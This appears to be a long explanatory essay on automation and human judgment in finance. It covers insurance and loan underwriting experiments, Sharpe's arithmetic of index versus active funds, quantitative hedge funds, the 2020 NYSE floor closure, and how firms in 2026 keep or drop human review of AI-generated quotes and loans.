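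Deaths among healthy applicants are too rare to reveal underwriting mistakes quickly. Life insurers therefore give medical tests to a random sample of the applicants who qualify to skip them. If the results would have led to a worse rate for 5 percent of the sample, the insurer can estimate that it misjudged about 5 percent of the applicants who skipped the tests. Random tests may also discourage lying, because a smoker can't be sure of avoiding one. Insurers can also order doctors' records after a policy has started and have an underwriter compare them with the application.

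Life underwriters therefore still decide the difficult applications and check a random sample of the easy ones that the software decides. Under random checks, unlike a system in which a person approves every decision, most applicants get a policy before anyone has looked at their file. Random checks are also much cheaper. In the example, fully testing one applicant in 20 would cost about $7,500, compared with $150,000 for testing all of them.

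### How regulation shaped the formulas

American states regulate insurance prices closely. Jin and Vasserman note that car insurers must publish filings explaining their pricing rules in every state except Wyoming, and that regulators can check the rating factors against past claims. This may have encouraged automation, because a formula can be set out in a filing more easily than an underwriter's intuition. Fifteen states also restrict the formulas by explicitly banning "price optimization", which includes charging customers more because they seem unlikely to leave.

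By June 2006, 48 states had taken some action on insurers' use of credit information. Many followed a model law that bars an insurer from refusing a customer or raising a rate solely because of credit. Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, while California and Massachusetts effectively kept it out by controlling rates. Such bans can survive competition because they cover every insurer in the state. Blonz and colleagues find that a ban in Washington State considerably weakened the link between credit and home insurance premiums.

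A ban on credit scores removes one input from the formula but doesn't require a person to make the decision. The Federal Trade Commission warned that insurers might respond by spending more on other data that predict the same risks, or by advertising where they expect to find people with good credit.

Regulators have started to treat driving data in a similar way. With a few exceptions, Maryland bars car insurers from making monitoring a condition of coverage. The Maryland Insurance Administration told legislators that a 2025 bill would stop insurers from cancelling or refusing policies because of the data. The agency also drafted a rule that would require insurers to tell customers what percentage of a premium increase came from monitoring.

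In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI for states to issue. It calls for insurers to have a written program for managing AI systems that affect customers, including systems they buy from other companies. Nine of the 16 insurers in Maryland's survey had such a program for the algorithms behind their driving monitors, and two more were preparing one. Under the bulletin, insurers should consider how much people are involved in the final decision when they choose their controls, but a person doesn't have to review every decision.

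## Stock pickers, index funds and quantitative managers

Lenders and insurers that automated usually won customers by predicting better than their rivals. In fund management, the biggest winner was the index fund, a cheap product that requires no predictions. An active manager researches companies and buys shares that look underpriced, whereas an index fund holds every share on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, normally in proportion to each company's market value. This takes very little judgment, so an index fund can charge much less.

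### Why the average stock picker can't beat the index

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, showed that active investors as a group must do worse than passive ones after costs, however skilled they are. Sharpe calls investors passive if they hold every share in the market in proportion to its value, and active if they do anything else. If passive investors own a fraction *p* of the market, then:

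market return = *p* × passive return + (1 − *p*) × active return

Passive investors hold the market, so they earn the market return before costs. The market return is the average of all investors' returns, weighted by their holdings, so active investors must also earn it on average before costs. If the market returns 7 percent, passive investors who pay 0.05 percent in costs keep 6.95 percent, and active investors who pay 0.75 percent keep an average of 6.25 percent.

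The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The average counts dollars, so a large fund matters more than a small one.
- Active investors include everyone who isn't passive. Professionals could beat the market as a group if amateurs lost enough money to them.
- Passive investors buy before the period begins and don't trade until it ends.
- Active investing costs more.

If every stock picker became twice as good at research, they would still earn the market return on average, minus the cost of that research. The success of index funds is therefore poor evidence that people judge companies badly. Freddie Mac's test of mortgage underwriters is better evidence about human judgment, because whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on how well other lenders judge borrowers.

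Fees alone can make a large difference over time. At 7 percent a year before fees, $10,000 grows in 30 years to about $75,000 with an annual fee of 0.05 percent, but to about $62,000 with a fee of 0.75 percent. These fees are close to the 2025 averages in *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026), by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. Those averages were 0.05 percent for stock index mutual funds and 0.64 percent for active ones.

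### Index funds have to trade too

The assumption that passive investors don't trade is wrong over longer periods, because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, calculates that someone who owned the whole US stock market in 1926 and never traded again would have owned only about 60 percent of it ten years later. To keep holding the market, passive investors have to buy new shares, often from active investors who paid less for them.

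Changes to an index create a similar cost. When a company joins the S&P 500, every fund that tracks the index has to buy its shares at about the same time. Pedersen cites Petajisto (2011), who found that the share prices of added companies rose by an average of 8.8 percent between the announcement and the change. Active investors could buy early and sell to the index funds at the higher price. Petajisto estimated that such changes cost S&P 500 index investors at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year.

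So active investors can beat index funds before fees, but probably not by enough to cover their higher fees. Suppose index funds lose 0.25 points a year this way. Index funds that invest mainly in US shares held 19 percent of the US stock market at the end of 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026). The owners of the other 81 percent share the gain, which adds about 0.06 points to their average return. They finish about 0.31 points ahead of the index funds before fees, which is roughly half of the 0.59-point difference in average fees.

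Pedersen, a principal at the investment firm AQR, also accepts that the gain may be smaller than typical fees. But the gain would grow if most investors became passive. If everyone did, nobody would check whether a new company's shares were worth their price, and almost any company could sell shares at any price until investors lost confidence. Pedersen therefore expects index funds to keep growing without ever taking over the whole market.

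### How many active funds beat the index

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns fees from funds that track its indexes, regularly counts how many active funds beat those indexes. Its *Measuring the Managers* (2026) reports that most active funds investing in large US companies beat the S&P 500 in only three of 25 years. In 2025, 79 percent of these funds trailed the index. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67 percent did so in the first half of 2026. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95 percent of all US stock funds trailed a broader S&P index (Swedroe, *Active Management's Persistent Failure*).

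Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) instead compares active funds with index funds that people can buy, after fees. The table shows the percentage of active funds that beat the average index fund of their type, counting funds that closed as failures.

| Type of fund | One year to June 2026 | Ten years to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | just over 40% | 25% |
| Large US companies | 27% | 13% |
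| Medium-sized US companies | 47% | 25% |
| Small US companies | 49% | 29% |
| Real estate | 61% | 43% |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% |

Bond managers did best over ten years, though Morningstar notes that they tend to take more credit risk than index funds do.

Over ten years, 33 percent of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat their index competitors, compared with 20 percent of the most expensive fifth. Two thirds of the cheapest funds failed, so fees can't be the only reason active funds fail. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty find in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* that 67 percent of the large-company stock accounts that managers ran for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, even before fees.

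That result is consistent with Sharpe's argument, which is about the average dollar rather than the number of managers who win. Sharpe also pointed out that smaller managers tend to favor smaller companies, so a simple count makes active managers look especially bad when the largest companies do best, as they did in 2025.

Some managers may be good enough to justify their fees, but investors have trouble finding them. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* that only 4.5 percent of large-company funds stayed in the top half of performers for five years in a row. If performance were pure luck, about 6 percent of those that started in the top half would have stayed there.

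Large investors may choose better managers because they can afford to research them. Pedersen cites an estimate that managers working for institutions beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 points after. An index fund is usually the safer choice for ordinary savers, who can't easily do this research.

### Why the money took decades to move

Fund companies first offered index mutual funds in the 1970s, but in 2010 index funds held only 19 percent of the money in American long-term funds, which exclude money market funds. Their share rose to 28 percent in 2015, 40 percent in 2020 and 52 percent in 2025. The shift was gradual because fund investors, unlike the traders who left London's Bund pit, gain little when others switch.

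The way brokers were paid also slowed the change. A broker who relies on sales commissions has little reason to recommend a fund that doesn't pay one. If the client pays the adviser directly, the adviser can recommend a cheap fund without losing income. In 2000, 46 percent of long-term mutual fund sales went to versions with neither a sales commission nor an annual marketing fee, and by 2025 that share had risen to 92 percent.

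Some rules helped index funds by drawing attention to fees. A 1974 law requires the people who run workplace retirement plans to act in the members' interest and pay only reasonable expenses. In 2012 the Department of Labor began requiring clearer disclosure of fees to employers and plan members. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Tibble v. Edison* that plan managers must keep monitoring the investments they offer. The employees in that case had complained that their plan used expensive versions of funds when cheaper ones were available.

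An employer worried about a similar lawsuit has a good reason to offer index funds. But these rules favor low fees rather than computers, and a stock picker who charged 0.05 percent would benefit too. Index funds' share also grew fairly steadily before and after 2012, which suggests that the disclosure rules were not the main cause, though it doesn't rule out a gradual effect.

By June 2026, index funds held $21.88 trillion and active funds $18.83 trillion, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). That month, investors added a net $119 billion to index funds and withdrew about $8 billion from active ones. They took $36 billion out of active stock funds but put almost as much into active bond funds.

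Active managers lost market share, but their funds grew from about $8 trillion in 2010 to about $17.6 trillion at the end of 2025 because rising markets more than made up for withdrawals. The average fee for active stock mutual funds fell from 0.96 to 0.64 percent over those years, but since assets more than doubled, active managers may well have earned more in total. In about 50 years, rivals with much lower costs have taken a large part of active managers' business but haven't forced them out.

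### Computers that try to beat the market

A quantitative, or systematic, fund uses computer models to choose its trades. It is meant to beat the market, as a stock picker's fund is, so comparing the two reveals more about human judgment than comparing either with an index fund.

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, studied more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They called a fund systematic if its description included terms such as "algorithm", "computer" or "model", and discretionary otherwise. They then removed the part of each group's return that an investor could have earned from well-known strategies, such as holding shares or buying recent winners. The table shows the return that remained each year after fees and its volatility, a measure of how much it varied. Macro funds bet on broad movements in, for example, currencies and interest rates.

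| Fund type | Remaining return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% |
| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The systematic macro funds earned three times as much as the discretionary funds but took about twice the risk. If an investor had put less money into the systematic funds to bring volatility down to 5.1 percent, they would have earned about 2.3 percent, compared with 1.6 percent from the discretionary funds. Harvey and colleagues conclude that people and computers performed about equally well after adjusting for risk. All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, so they had no obvious reason to favor the human managers. However, they sorted funds by a few words, a crude method that probably put some in the wrong group.

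At the end of 2014, systematic funds still made up only 31 percent of hedge funds and managed 26 percent of the assets. Harvey and colleagues say that some large investors avoided them out of distrust. Systematic funds weren't clearly better than human managers, so this isn't an example of people surviving competition from a clearly superior machine.

Abis compared quantitative and discretionary US stock mutual funds from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to sort them by their prospectuses. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, quantitative funds did better in normal times and discretionary funds did better in recessions. A likely reason is that a person can switch from comparing companies to studying the whole economy, while a model continues with the task it was designed for. But the period included only two US recessions, so this is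 weak evidence for a general rule.

People also still run most active stock funds. Devresse (2026), in *A Comparative Performance Analysis of Quantitative and Discretionary Approaches*, classed only 222 of the 3,028 US funds in a sample from 2000 to 2024 as quantitative.

### Combining analysts with a model

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared professional analysts' forecasts of share returns with those of an AI model trained on company reports, industry trends and economic data. The model was more accurate a little over half the time. It did best when there was a lot of clear public information. Analysts did better when a forecast depended on knowing an industry well, for example when a company was in financial trouble or much of its value lay in patents and brands.

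Adding the analysts' forecasts to the model's data produced predictions that were more accurate than the analysts' or the model's alone, and prevented many of the largest errors. So the analysts knew something useful that the model's own predictions didn't reflect. But the researchers combined the forecasts statistically. An analyst who instead reads the model's answer and decides whether to change it might add less, or make the forecast worse.

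*Man versus machine*, a study of hedge funds summarized by the website Such Science, found that funds using AI and machine learning had the highest average returns and that funds combining human and automated decisions had the lowest. But the managers chose their own methods, and some may have brought people in because their models were already doing badly, so the study doesn't show that adding a person to a successful fund would lower its returns.

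### When a good strategy stops working

Suppose a fund uses a model to discover that shares usually rise 3 percent in the week after a certain kind of announcement. If it is the first to trade on this pattern, it can buy immediately and earn most of the 3 percent. Once many funds do the same, the price jumps within seconds of the announcement, and slower funds earn almost nothing.

Harvey and colleagues give the example of following price trends in futures markets, which became widely known only after hedge funds had profited from it. They expect funds to need new strategies to stay successful. Credit scoring is more durable, because a borrower with a poor repayment record doesn't become safer when a second lender notices the record.

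This process threatens models as well as people. A fund manager who fires every researcher because today's model works may have nobody to develop the next one. That is a reason to keep researchers, but not to pay someone to approve each trade, especially where a delay would let faster traders move first.

### What people still decide

Even index funds depend on some human decisions. A committee at S&P chooses the companies in the S&P 500, using published requirements and its own judgment. In September 2020 it passed over Tesla, which had met the requirements, and Tesla did not join until December. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Indexed Asset Survey 2025* counts $19.8 trillion in funds and derivatives tied to the firm's indexes. A few people's decisions therefore move far more money than most stock pickers handle. People at systematic funds choose the data, design the models and set risk limits,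 but rarely decide individual trades.

Private markets are harder to automate in this way. An index fund can buy a small piece of every listed company, but as Pedersen points out, no investor can demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as everyone else. Somebody has to find the deal and negotiate the price, and the sellers can turn an investor away.

Many investors still pay for a chance to beat the market. Exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, began mainly as index products, but active ones held a record $1.82 trillion worldwide in October 2025, according to the research firm ETFGI (2025). Some of these active funds follow formulas, so their growth doesn't necessarily mean more work for human stock pickers.

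## Tests of whether human judgment still adds value

Researchers improved an AI model's share forecasts by adding stock analysts' forecasts to its data. A lender that employs underwriters alongside its software instead assumes that decisions turn out better when a person makes them or can change them. Several experiments have tested this assumption on real loans, and the pandemic created natural experiments in 2020 at car lenders and on the New York trading floor.

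### A random draw between underwriters and software

In 2013 one of the ten largest American car lenders introduced software that could decide applications without an underwriter. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to the software or an underwriter. The experiment covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, and about 140,000 of them became loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

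In Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), an earlier presentation of the study, the underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4 percent, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software charged 0.44 points more interest, yet its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default.

Lenders normally give human underwriters the harder files, which makes the underwriters look worse than they are. The random draw removed that problem, but the profit figures are per loan and don't account for how many loans were made. Car lenders bid against each other for a dealership's loans, and underwriters who offered lower rates may have won more of them. If the underwriters made about 10 percent more loans than the software, their total profit would have been similar before subtracting their wages.

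Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender required a special exception and a higher rate when a loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. On a $10,000 car, an underwriter could offer a competitive rate on a $12,400 loan but not on a $12,600 one. Underwriters approved unusually risky borrowers just below the limit and charged them less than the software did, probably to win the business. The software earned 7.5 points more profit on these loans, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower.

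The lender might have closed some of that gap by paying underwriters differently, but the software still earned 2.3 points more on loans with similar ratios that weren't just below the limit.

Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse while the software's stayed fairly stable. The study called a loan complex if a statistical prediction of default was likely to be far off. If this lender had automated the easy loans and kept people for the hard ones, it would have given the underwriters the loans they handled worst.

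A likely reason is that the underwriters had little information that the software lacked. They worked for a company that bought loans from dealerships, so they rarely had a chance to get to know a borrower. A complex file mostly gave them more numbers to weigh, which software does well.

### When people know something the model doesn't

Companies that sell goods on credit often know their customers much better. A supplier that delivers now and accepts payment next month is lending to its customer, and its staff may have visited the customer's premises or seen the customer's plans for future orders.

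Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 such suppliers, which together had nearly 500,000 customers. All used Credit2B, a service whose AI model scores each customer's likelihood of paying on time and recommends a credit limit. On November 30, 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower the limit if they had information of their own. The others still saw only the model's recommendation.

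Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 percent more at the suppliers with the slider. These suppliers mostly made many small cuts in credit and fewer, larger increases. Their total lending didn't change, so the gain seems to have come from moving credit to better customers.

That gain came almost entirely from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For public companies, and for private ones that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Human knowledge helped only with companies that had very little public information for a model to use, and there will be fewer of these as more companies have information about them online.

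The experiment compared more human discretion with less, because some suppliers in the other group could also depart from the recommendation under their own company's rules. The experiment was also short, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

Customers in the supplier study were hard to judge because there was little information about them, whereas the complex car loans were hard to judge even with a full file. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Involving a person in a hard case makes sense only if that person can get information that isn't available to the model.

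### A lender that brought people back

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and then an AI system made all of them until mid-2023. The company then hired experienced officers from other lenders and gave them the final say over the AI's recommendations.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24 percent, so the AI could no longer make up for high risks by charging more. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more. This is only one company, but competition was one of its reasons for adding people.

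The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend and on what terms. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. The table compares the AI's recommendations with the officers' decisions on about 18,500 loans from 2024.

| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
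| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | 13,377 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

According to the study's introduction, officers raised profits on average, but its results show a small fall. Officers did better than the AI's terms on 52 percent of the loans, but some very large losses outweighed those gains.

Neither version shows whether the company was right to bring people back. The AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of these loans, so its "profit" on them is an estimate of what the company would have earned if it had made them anyway on the AI's terms. If those loans were profitable, the officers brought in business that the AI would have turned away, but the comparison doesn't count this in their favor. The data also leave out applications that officers rejected, some of which may have been good.

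The study is more useful for identifying when loan officers help. An officer's contribution to profit was higher by about 0.9 percent of the loan amount when the officer's notes mentioned that the borrower's family would support the loan. It was about 1 percent lower when the officer and borrower came from the same hometown, which suggests favoritism, and about 0.6 percent lower for loans approved in the last working hour on a Friday.

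Officers also did worse, by about 1.4 percent of the loan amount, when borrowers already had loans from other institutions. Those files contain more financial information to combine, as the complex car loans did. These are correlations, but they fit the pattern in the two experiments.

In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by their default rates as well as the number of loans they approved. Soft information then added more to profit, and hometown ties no longer had a clear effect. But complex files and fatigue did more damage than before. Better incentives can therefore stop officers from doing favors without preventing the mistakes they make when they are tired or a file is complex.

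### Overruling the model only occasionally

The car lender's underwriters decided loans by themselves. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first has an easier job, because the model is usually right and the reviewer can concentrate on the exceptions.

Suppose a lender's model gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer who overrules it 40 times and is right 30 times corrects 30 mistakes and adds 10, which leaves 30. A reviewer who overrules it 200 times and is right 40 times corrects 40 mistakes but adds 160, which leaves 170, more than three times as many as the model made on its own.

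*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found a similar pattern in a field experiment where loan evaluators received an algorithm's recommendations and some could also see the main factors behind each one. In an Arizona State University interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the gains came from fairly few cases where the algorithm was wrong and an evaluator corrected it. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

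Seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't make evaluators overrule it much more often, but it helped them choose which decisions to overrule. Evaluators were most useful when they noticed that the reasons contradicted each other. Most of the benefit came from approving good borrowers whom the algorithm would have rejected, without approving many more bad ones.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both the machine's explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. The combination also reduced gender bias. Useful review therefore takes more staff time than a quick look at the model's score, because the reviewer has to read the file.

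Sometimes review makes little difference to quality. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks revised an AI model's investment advice. They changed the kind of advice the bank gave without lowering its average quality. This counts against the worry that people will make a good model's work worse, but it isn't enough to justify paying bankers to review the advice.

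### Car lending when the past stopped being a guide

All these tests took place in fairly normal times, when a model's training data still resembled the loans it scored. The pandemic changed that in March 2020. Many borrowers lost their jobs, while government payments and pauses on debt repayments temporarily raised credit scores.

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) drew on differences in how much American car lenders still relied on human judgment. Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit decided almost all their loans by software, while Nissan's finance company decided more than half by hand and Fifth Third Bank decided all of them by hand. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022, which suggests that competition was not quickly forcing car lenders to use the same method.

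Lenders usually automate the safer applications, so comparing all automated loans with all manual ones would be misleading. Khoei instead looked at borrowers close to certain credit scores. At Nissan, for example, a borrower who scored just above 720 was noticeably more likely to get an automated decision than an otherwise similar borrower who scored just below. Volkswagen's finance company had thresholds like this at 660 and 700. Khoei compared defaults on either side of these thresholds before and after the pandemic began.

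Before the pandemic, automated and manual loans near the thresholds performed about equally well. After it began, the automated loans did worse. Khoei also compared lenders that automated everything with lenders that used both methods. For each comparison, the table shows how much worse automation did after the pandemic began, next to the average default rate among the loans studied.

| Default within | Near the thresholds: extra defaults | Average rate | Fully automated lenders: extra defaults | Average rate |
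|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 1.2% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points | 2.9% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 4.7% |

The estimates near the thresholds look too large to take literally. Crossing a threshold changed the method for only about 8.5 loans in every 100, so Khoei had to scale up a small difference in defaults to estimate the effect of automation. The comparison between lenders gives more believable numbers, but those lenders may have differed in other ways. Since both sets of estimates point in the same direction, people probably coped better with the shock, but how much better is uncertain.

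They seem to have done so by becoming more cautious. Underwriters approved smaller and shorter loans than the software did, and the loans covered less of the car's value. Khoei infers from these terms that underwriters expected layoffs in the industries hit hardest and distrusted the inflated credit scores. This is plausible, because anyone reading the news in April 2020 could have guessed that a restaurant worker's income was at risk, while a model could not reflect that risk until borrowers missed payments. The gap later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new data.

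Lenders couldn't quickly switch from software to underwriters when they needed to. Those that used both moved only about 2.6 percent of their loans to underwriters, because their underwriters were busy and new ones take time to train. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters.

Underwriters are therefore a little like insurance. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and spends an extra $1 million a year to keep some underwriters. If a crisis comes once in ten years and the underwriters then prevent 1,000 defaults that would have cost $12,000 each, the lender spends $10 million over the decade to save $12 million. But in the other nine years the underwriters look like a waste of money, and a manager who lays them off will report higher profits until the crisis comes. Khoei's data start in 2018, so they can't show whether car lenders also turned away from automated decisions in the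 2008 financial crisis.

### Two months without a trading floor

The pandemic also showed what the people left on the New York Stock Exchange floor contributed. The exchange closed the floor on March 23, 2020, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, and began to reopen it on May 26. Electronic trading continued throughout. About 80 percent of the exchange's volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*.

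Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared New York stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. When the New York trading floor closed, spreads in the New York stocks widened and prices became less accurate. University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors, temporary departures from a share's estimated value, rose by 2 to 6 percent.

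Share prices were swinging sharply at the time, and the pandemic may have hit companies listed in New York harder than those on Nasdaq. To help separate the floor's effect from the turmoil, Brogaard and colleagues also studied two partial reopenings. They conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch adds that customers get better results when they give a floor broker some freedom in how to carry out an order.

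The floor's effect on closing prices seems to have been quite different. The exchange sets each stock's final price of the day in an auction at 4:00 p.m., and funds use these prices to value their holdings. Most traders had to submit their auction orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter or cancel customers' orders until ten seconds before the close. The exchange left the floor brokers' orders out of its public updates until 3:55.

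Hu and Murphy (2020) find in *Vestigial Tails?* that this made the auction harder to predict. Before 3:55, the exchange's published preview of the auction price was off by more than 1 percent on average, compared with 0.1 percent on Nasdaq. About two thirds of the price change in the New York auction had reversed by the next morning, compared with one third on Nasdaq, which suggests that many of the changes had little to do with the shares' value.

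When the floor closed, the late orders stopped and the auction improved. The share of auction volume already matched at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent, and the error in the preview price fell by about 31 percent. The improvement disappeared when the floor reopened. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* also concludes that larger last-minute imbalances between buyers and sellers explain the stronger price reversals in New York.

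The two studies mostly agree if floor traders helped during the day but the special rules for their orders did harm at the close. A computer with the same ten-minute advantage could have done the same harm, so the closing auction is weak evidence against human judgment. The studies still conflict on one point, since Roesch reports that the auctions got worse too, but they may have measured auction quality differently.

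### Who pays for better decisions

Even if floor traders improved the market, the exchange could afford to keep them only if somebody paid for them. Suppose the floor saves investors $100 million a year by making prices more accurate, and the exchange handles a quarter of the trading. Its customers get about $25 million of the benefit, so that is the most it could charge them. In practice the limit would be much lower, because customers could move to a cheaper exchange and still benefit from the more accurate prices.

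Customers didn't seem to miss the floor enough to leave, even though the New York exchange had just published its own study crediting floor traders with saving investors millions of dollars a day. In May 2020, Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reported that the exchange had not lost significant market share during the closure, which had lasted two months. Everyone expected the floor to reopen, though, so customers might not have stayed if the closure had been permanent.

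The exchange had no simple way to charge for the more accurate prices that the floor provided during the day, but it could easily charge for late access to the closing auction. The fees for floor brokers' late orders could be more than twice the normal auction fee, and Hu and Murphy estimate that these fees earned the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. Late access probably made closing prices worse for everyone else. Hu and Murphy suggest that the late orders may partly subsidize the designated market makers' quoting during the day.

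The trading floor can also help the exchange attract listings. The head of Myomo, a small medical device company, told Quartz that he valued updates from its market maker, Virtu, on how the shares were trading, and that he liked the publicity. Myomo's shares once jumped 60 percent when its ticker symbol appeared on the screens above the floor. A company can choose New York over Nasdaq for this attention, whether or not people on the floor make better trading decisions than computers.

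A lender can profit from good judgment more directly than a trader on an exchange can. If an underwriter rejects a loan that would have lost $10,000, the lender saves $10,000, and its rivals get none of it. Human judgment should therefore be easier to pay for in lending, provided that it improves decisions.

The second part of the German savings bank experiment shows that customers may also value a person for other reasons. Yang and colleagues invited customers visiting a branch to invest in personal loans, using money the experiment provided. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and then made a final choice. Some heard that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

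Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. Knowing that the banker had used AI made little difference, so customers apparently didn't think a person and a machine together gave better advice than a person alone. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice rather than more confident in its quality. Since the advice was good, customers who followed it earned more, but a banker's involvement could also make bad advice more persuasive.

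Some firms already compete on this preference. Vanguard's advice service offers access to human advisers as well as software, while its competitor Wealthfront offers fully automated advice. But the experiment measured whether customers followed advice, not whether they would pay extra for a banker. It also suggests that customers care more about the banker's presence than about any improvement the banker makes, so a bank could satisfy them with a banker who passes on the model's advice without checking it.

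## Human review of AI decisions in 2026: what firms choose and what law requires

The German savings bank kept a banker between its AI model and the customer. Many insurers that cover businesses are making a similar choice about their underwriters. Cyber insurance for a company is harder to automate than car insurance, partly because the details arrive in emails and attachments instead of on a standard form. AI systems can now read those emails and prepare a quote, so each insurer must decide whether a person still checks the quote.

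### Underwriters who approve what software prepares

CFC, a London firm that underwrites specialist policies on behalf of insurers, began testing a system called Lane Assist on real cyber insurance applications in April 2026. The system reads a broker's email, picks out the details and recommends a quote based on CFC's existing rules. CFC (2026) said an underwriter would check and approve every recommendation before the firm issued anything. Its chief underwriting officer wrote in August that human expertise remained at the center of every underwriting decision (Line 2026, *4 changes helping brokers deliver more value to clients*). The head of its US business took the same position in November (Sellers 2026, *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*).

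Databricks, a software company that supplies CFC, says the system splits an underwriter's work into about a hundred small decisions and gives each to a separate AI agent. It reports that an average quote now takes about 14 minutes from the broker's email, down from days, and costs at most a tenth as much to prepare. The underwriter still makes the final decision and negotiates the price. As a supplier, Databricks has an interest in making the project sound successful, so these figures may be flattering.

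According to the same account, CFC wins more business because it often replies first. If so, an underwriter who leaves a finished quote until the next morning may lose the sale, and CFC has a reason to keep the check short.

CFC also sells policies online, including through more than 25 quoting platforms. Nearly 40 percent of its new business inquiries arrive through digital channels (Araullo 2026, *CFC pilots agentic AI system that underwrites in seconds*). An underwriter probably doesn't look at each simple online quote before the broker sees it, so Line's phrase "every underwriting decision" may be too broad.

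Other insurers seem to use AI similarly. S&P Global (2026) reports that the most persuasive AI tools at a London insurance technology conference organized information for underwriters rather than fully automating underwriting.

In June 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 350 senior commercial underwriters in the United States and Britain. The sponsor was hyperexponential, which sells AI software to insurers. Its *Underwriters say losing senior judgment is their biggest fear* (September 2026) reports that "AI suggests, I approve" was the most popular arrangement for every task in the survey. Even for loading data from applications, only 34 percent were comfortable with AI working entirely alone.

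Among underwriters who used AI, 51 percent said its main contribution was saving time on administration, and 21 percent said it was improving their decisions. Rosanes (2026), in *Underwriters say AI is saving time, not improving decisions*, warns readers to keep the sponsor's commercial interest in mind. The underwriters also had an interest, since they make decisions for a living and want to go on doing so, though their employers may eventually not want them to.

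The survey is more informative about training. Forty-four percent of the underwriters named losing senior colleagues' judgment before it is passed on among their top three concerns, more than named any other issue. Yet their firms planned to put only 8 percent of their investment over the next 12 to 18 months into coaching and knowledge-transfer technology, the smallest share of any category. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that people will stop learning work they think software will take over. An insurer could keep its approval step for years while gradually running out of people who can tell a bad quote from a good one.

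### Loans and policies that nobody checks

Some firms have already removed human review from most of their decisions. Upstart, whose software approves loans for other lenders, reports that more than 90 percent of its loans involve no human intervention on its part. It handled a record 558,000 loans worth $4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). That suggests about half a million automated loans in three months, although partner lenders may have checked some of them. The average loan was about $7,500, so a $100 review would have cost 1.3 percent of the amount lent, compared with 0.05 percent for a $200,000 mortgage.

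The insurer Ki uses an algorithm to cover commercial risks at Lloyd's of London, a market where several insurers often share one large policy. A lead insurer sets the price and terms, and others decide whether to take a share. Ki only takes shares in policies that other insurers lead, and it advertises quotes "in seconds, not days".

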